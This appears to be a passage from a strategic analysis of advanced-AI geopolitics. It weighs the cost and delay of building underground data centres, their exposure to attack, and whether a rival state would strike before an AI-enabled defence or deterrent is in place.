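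Building a data centre underground protects the chips themselves, but it is slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which adds several years, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a very large computer underground is difficult, and they think expanding the site tenfold afterwards would be prohibitively hard. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

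The cost of an underground data centre looks less daunting now than it did in March 2025. Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, and Brookings cites projections that the largest cloud companies together will spend more than a trillion dollars a year by 2027. Time is the bigger obstacle. If an ordinary site takes a year to build, an underground one started at the same time opens two to four years after it. At the recent pace, the size of the largest site grows more than tenfold in two years, so the underground site could be far too small by the time it opened. A state could avoid this only by planning for a much larger site from the start or by finding methods that needed fewer chips.

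Even a finished bunker would be vulnerable to some attacks, because some of its power and cooling equipment is likely to remain near the surface. The bunker could still put the project in a zone of immunity against a country without powerful penetrating bombs. But excavation on this scale would be visible for years, giving an attacker ample warning, and that warning might prompt the attack, as with Iran's unfinished underground sites.

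A strike loses the most value once the AI can defend its owner. The AI might keep hackers out, guide air defences or design new weapons for retaliation. Software repairs can take effect within weeks, but a new interceptor has to be tested and manufactured, however quickly an AI designs it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Until the owner builds a defence that can stop them, a rival can still destroy the buildings the AI depends on. An attack during that period may be worth more to the rival than an earlier one, because it would be the last chance to succeed.

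Deterrence, unlike defence, can close the rival's window while its missiles could still destroy the data centres, if the owner's new weapons make retaliation too terrible to risk. An owner that relies on deterrence has to let its rival know about these weapons, but a rival that expects bluffing may not believe in them without a demonstration. An owner with an effective defence has less need to reveal it, and may prefer to keep it secret so that the rival can't study it and look for a way round it. The rival might then discover that it was too late only when its attack failed.
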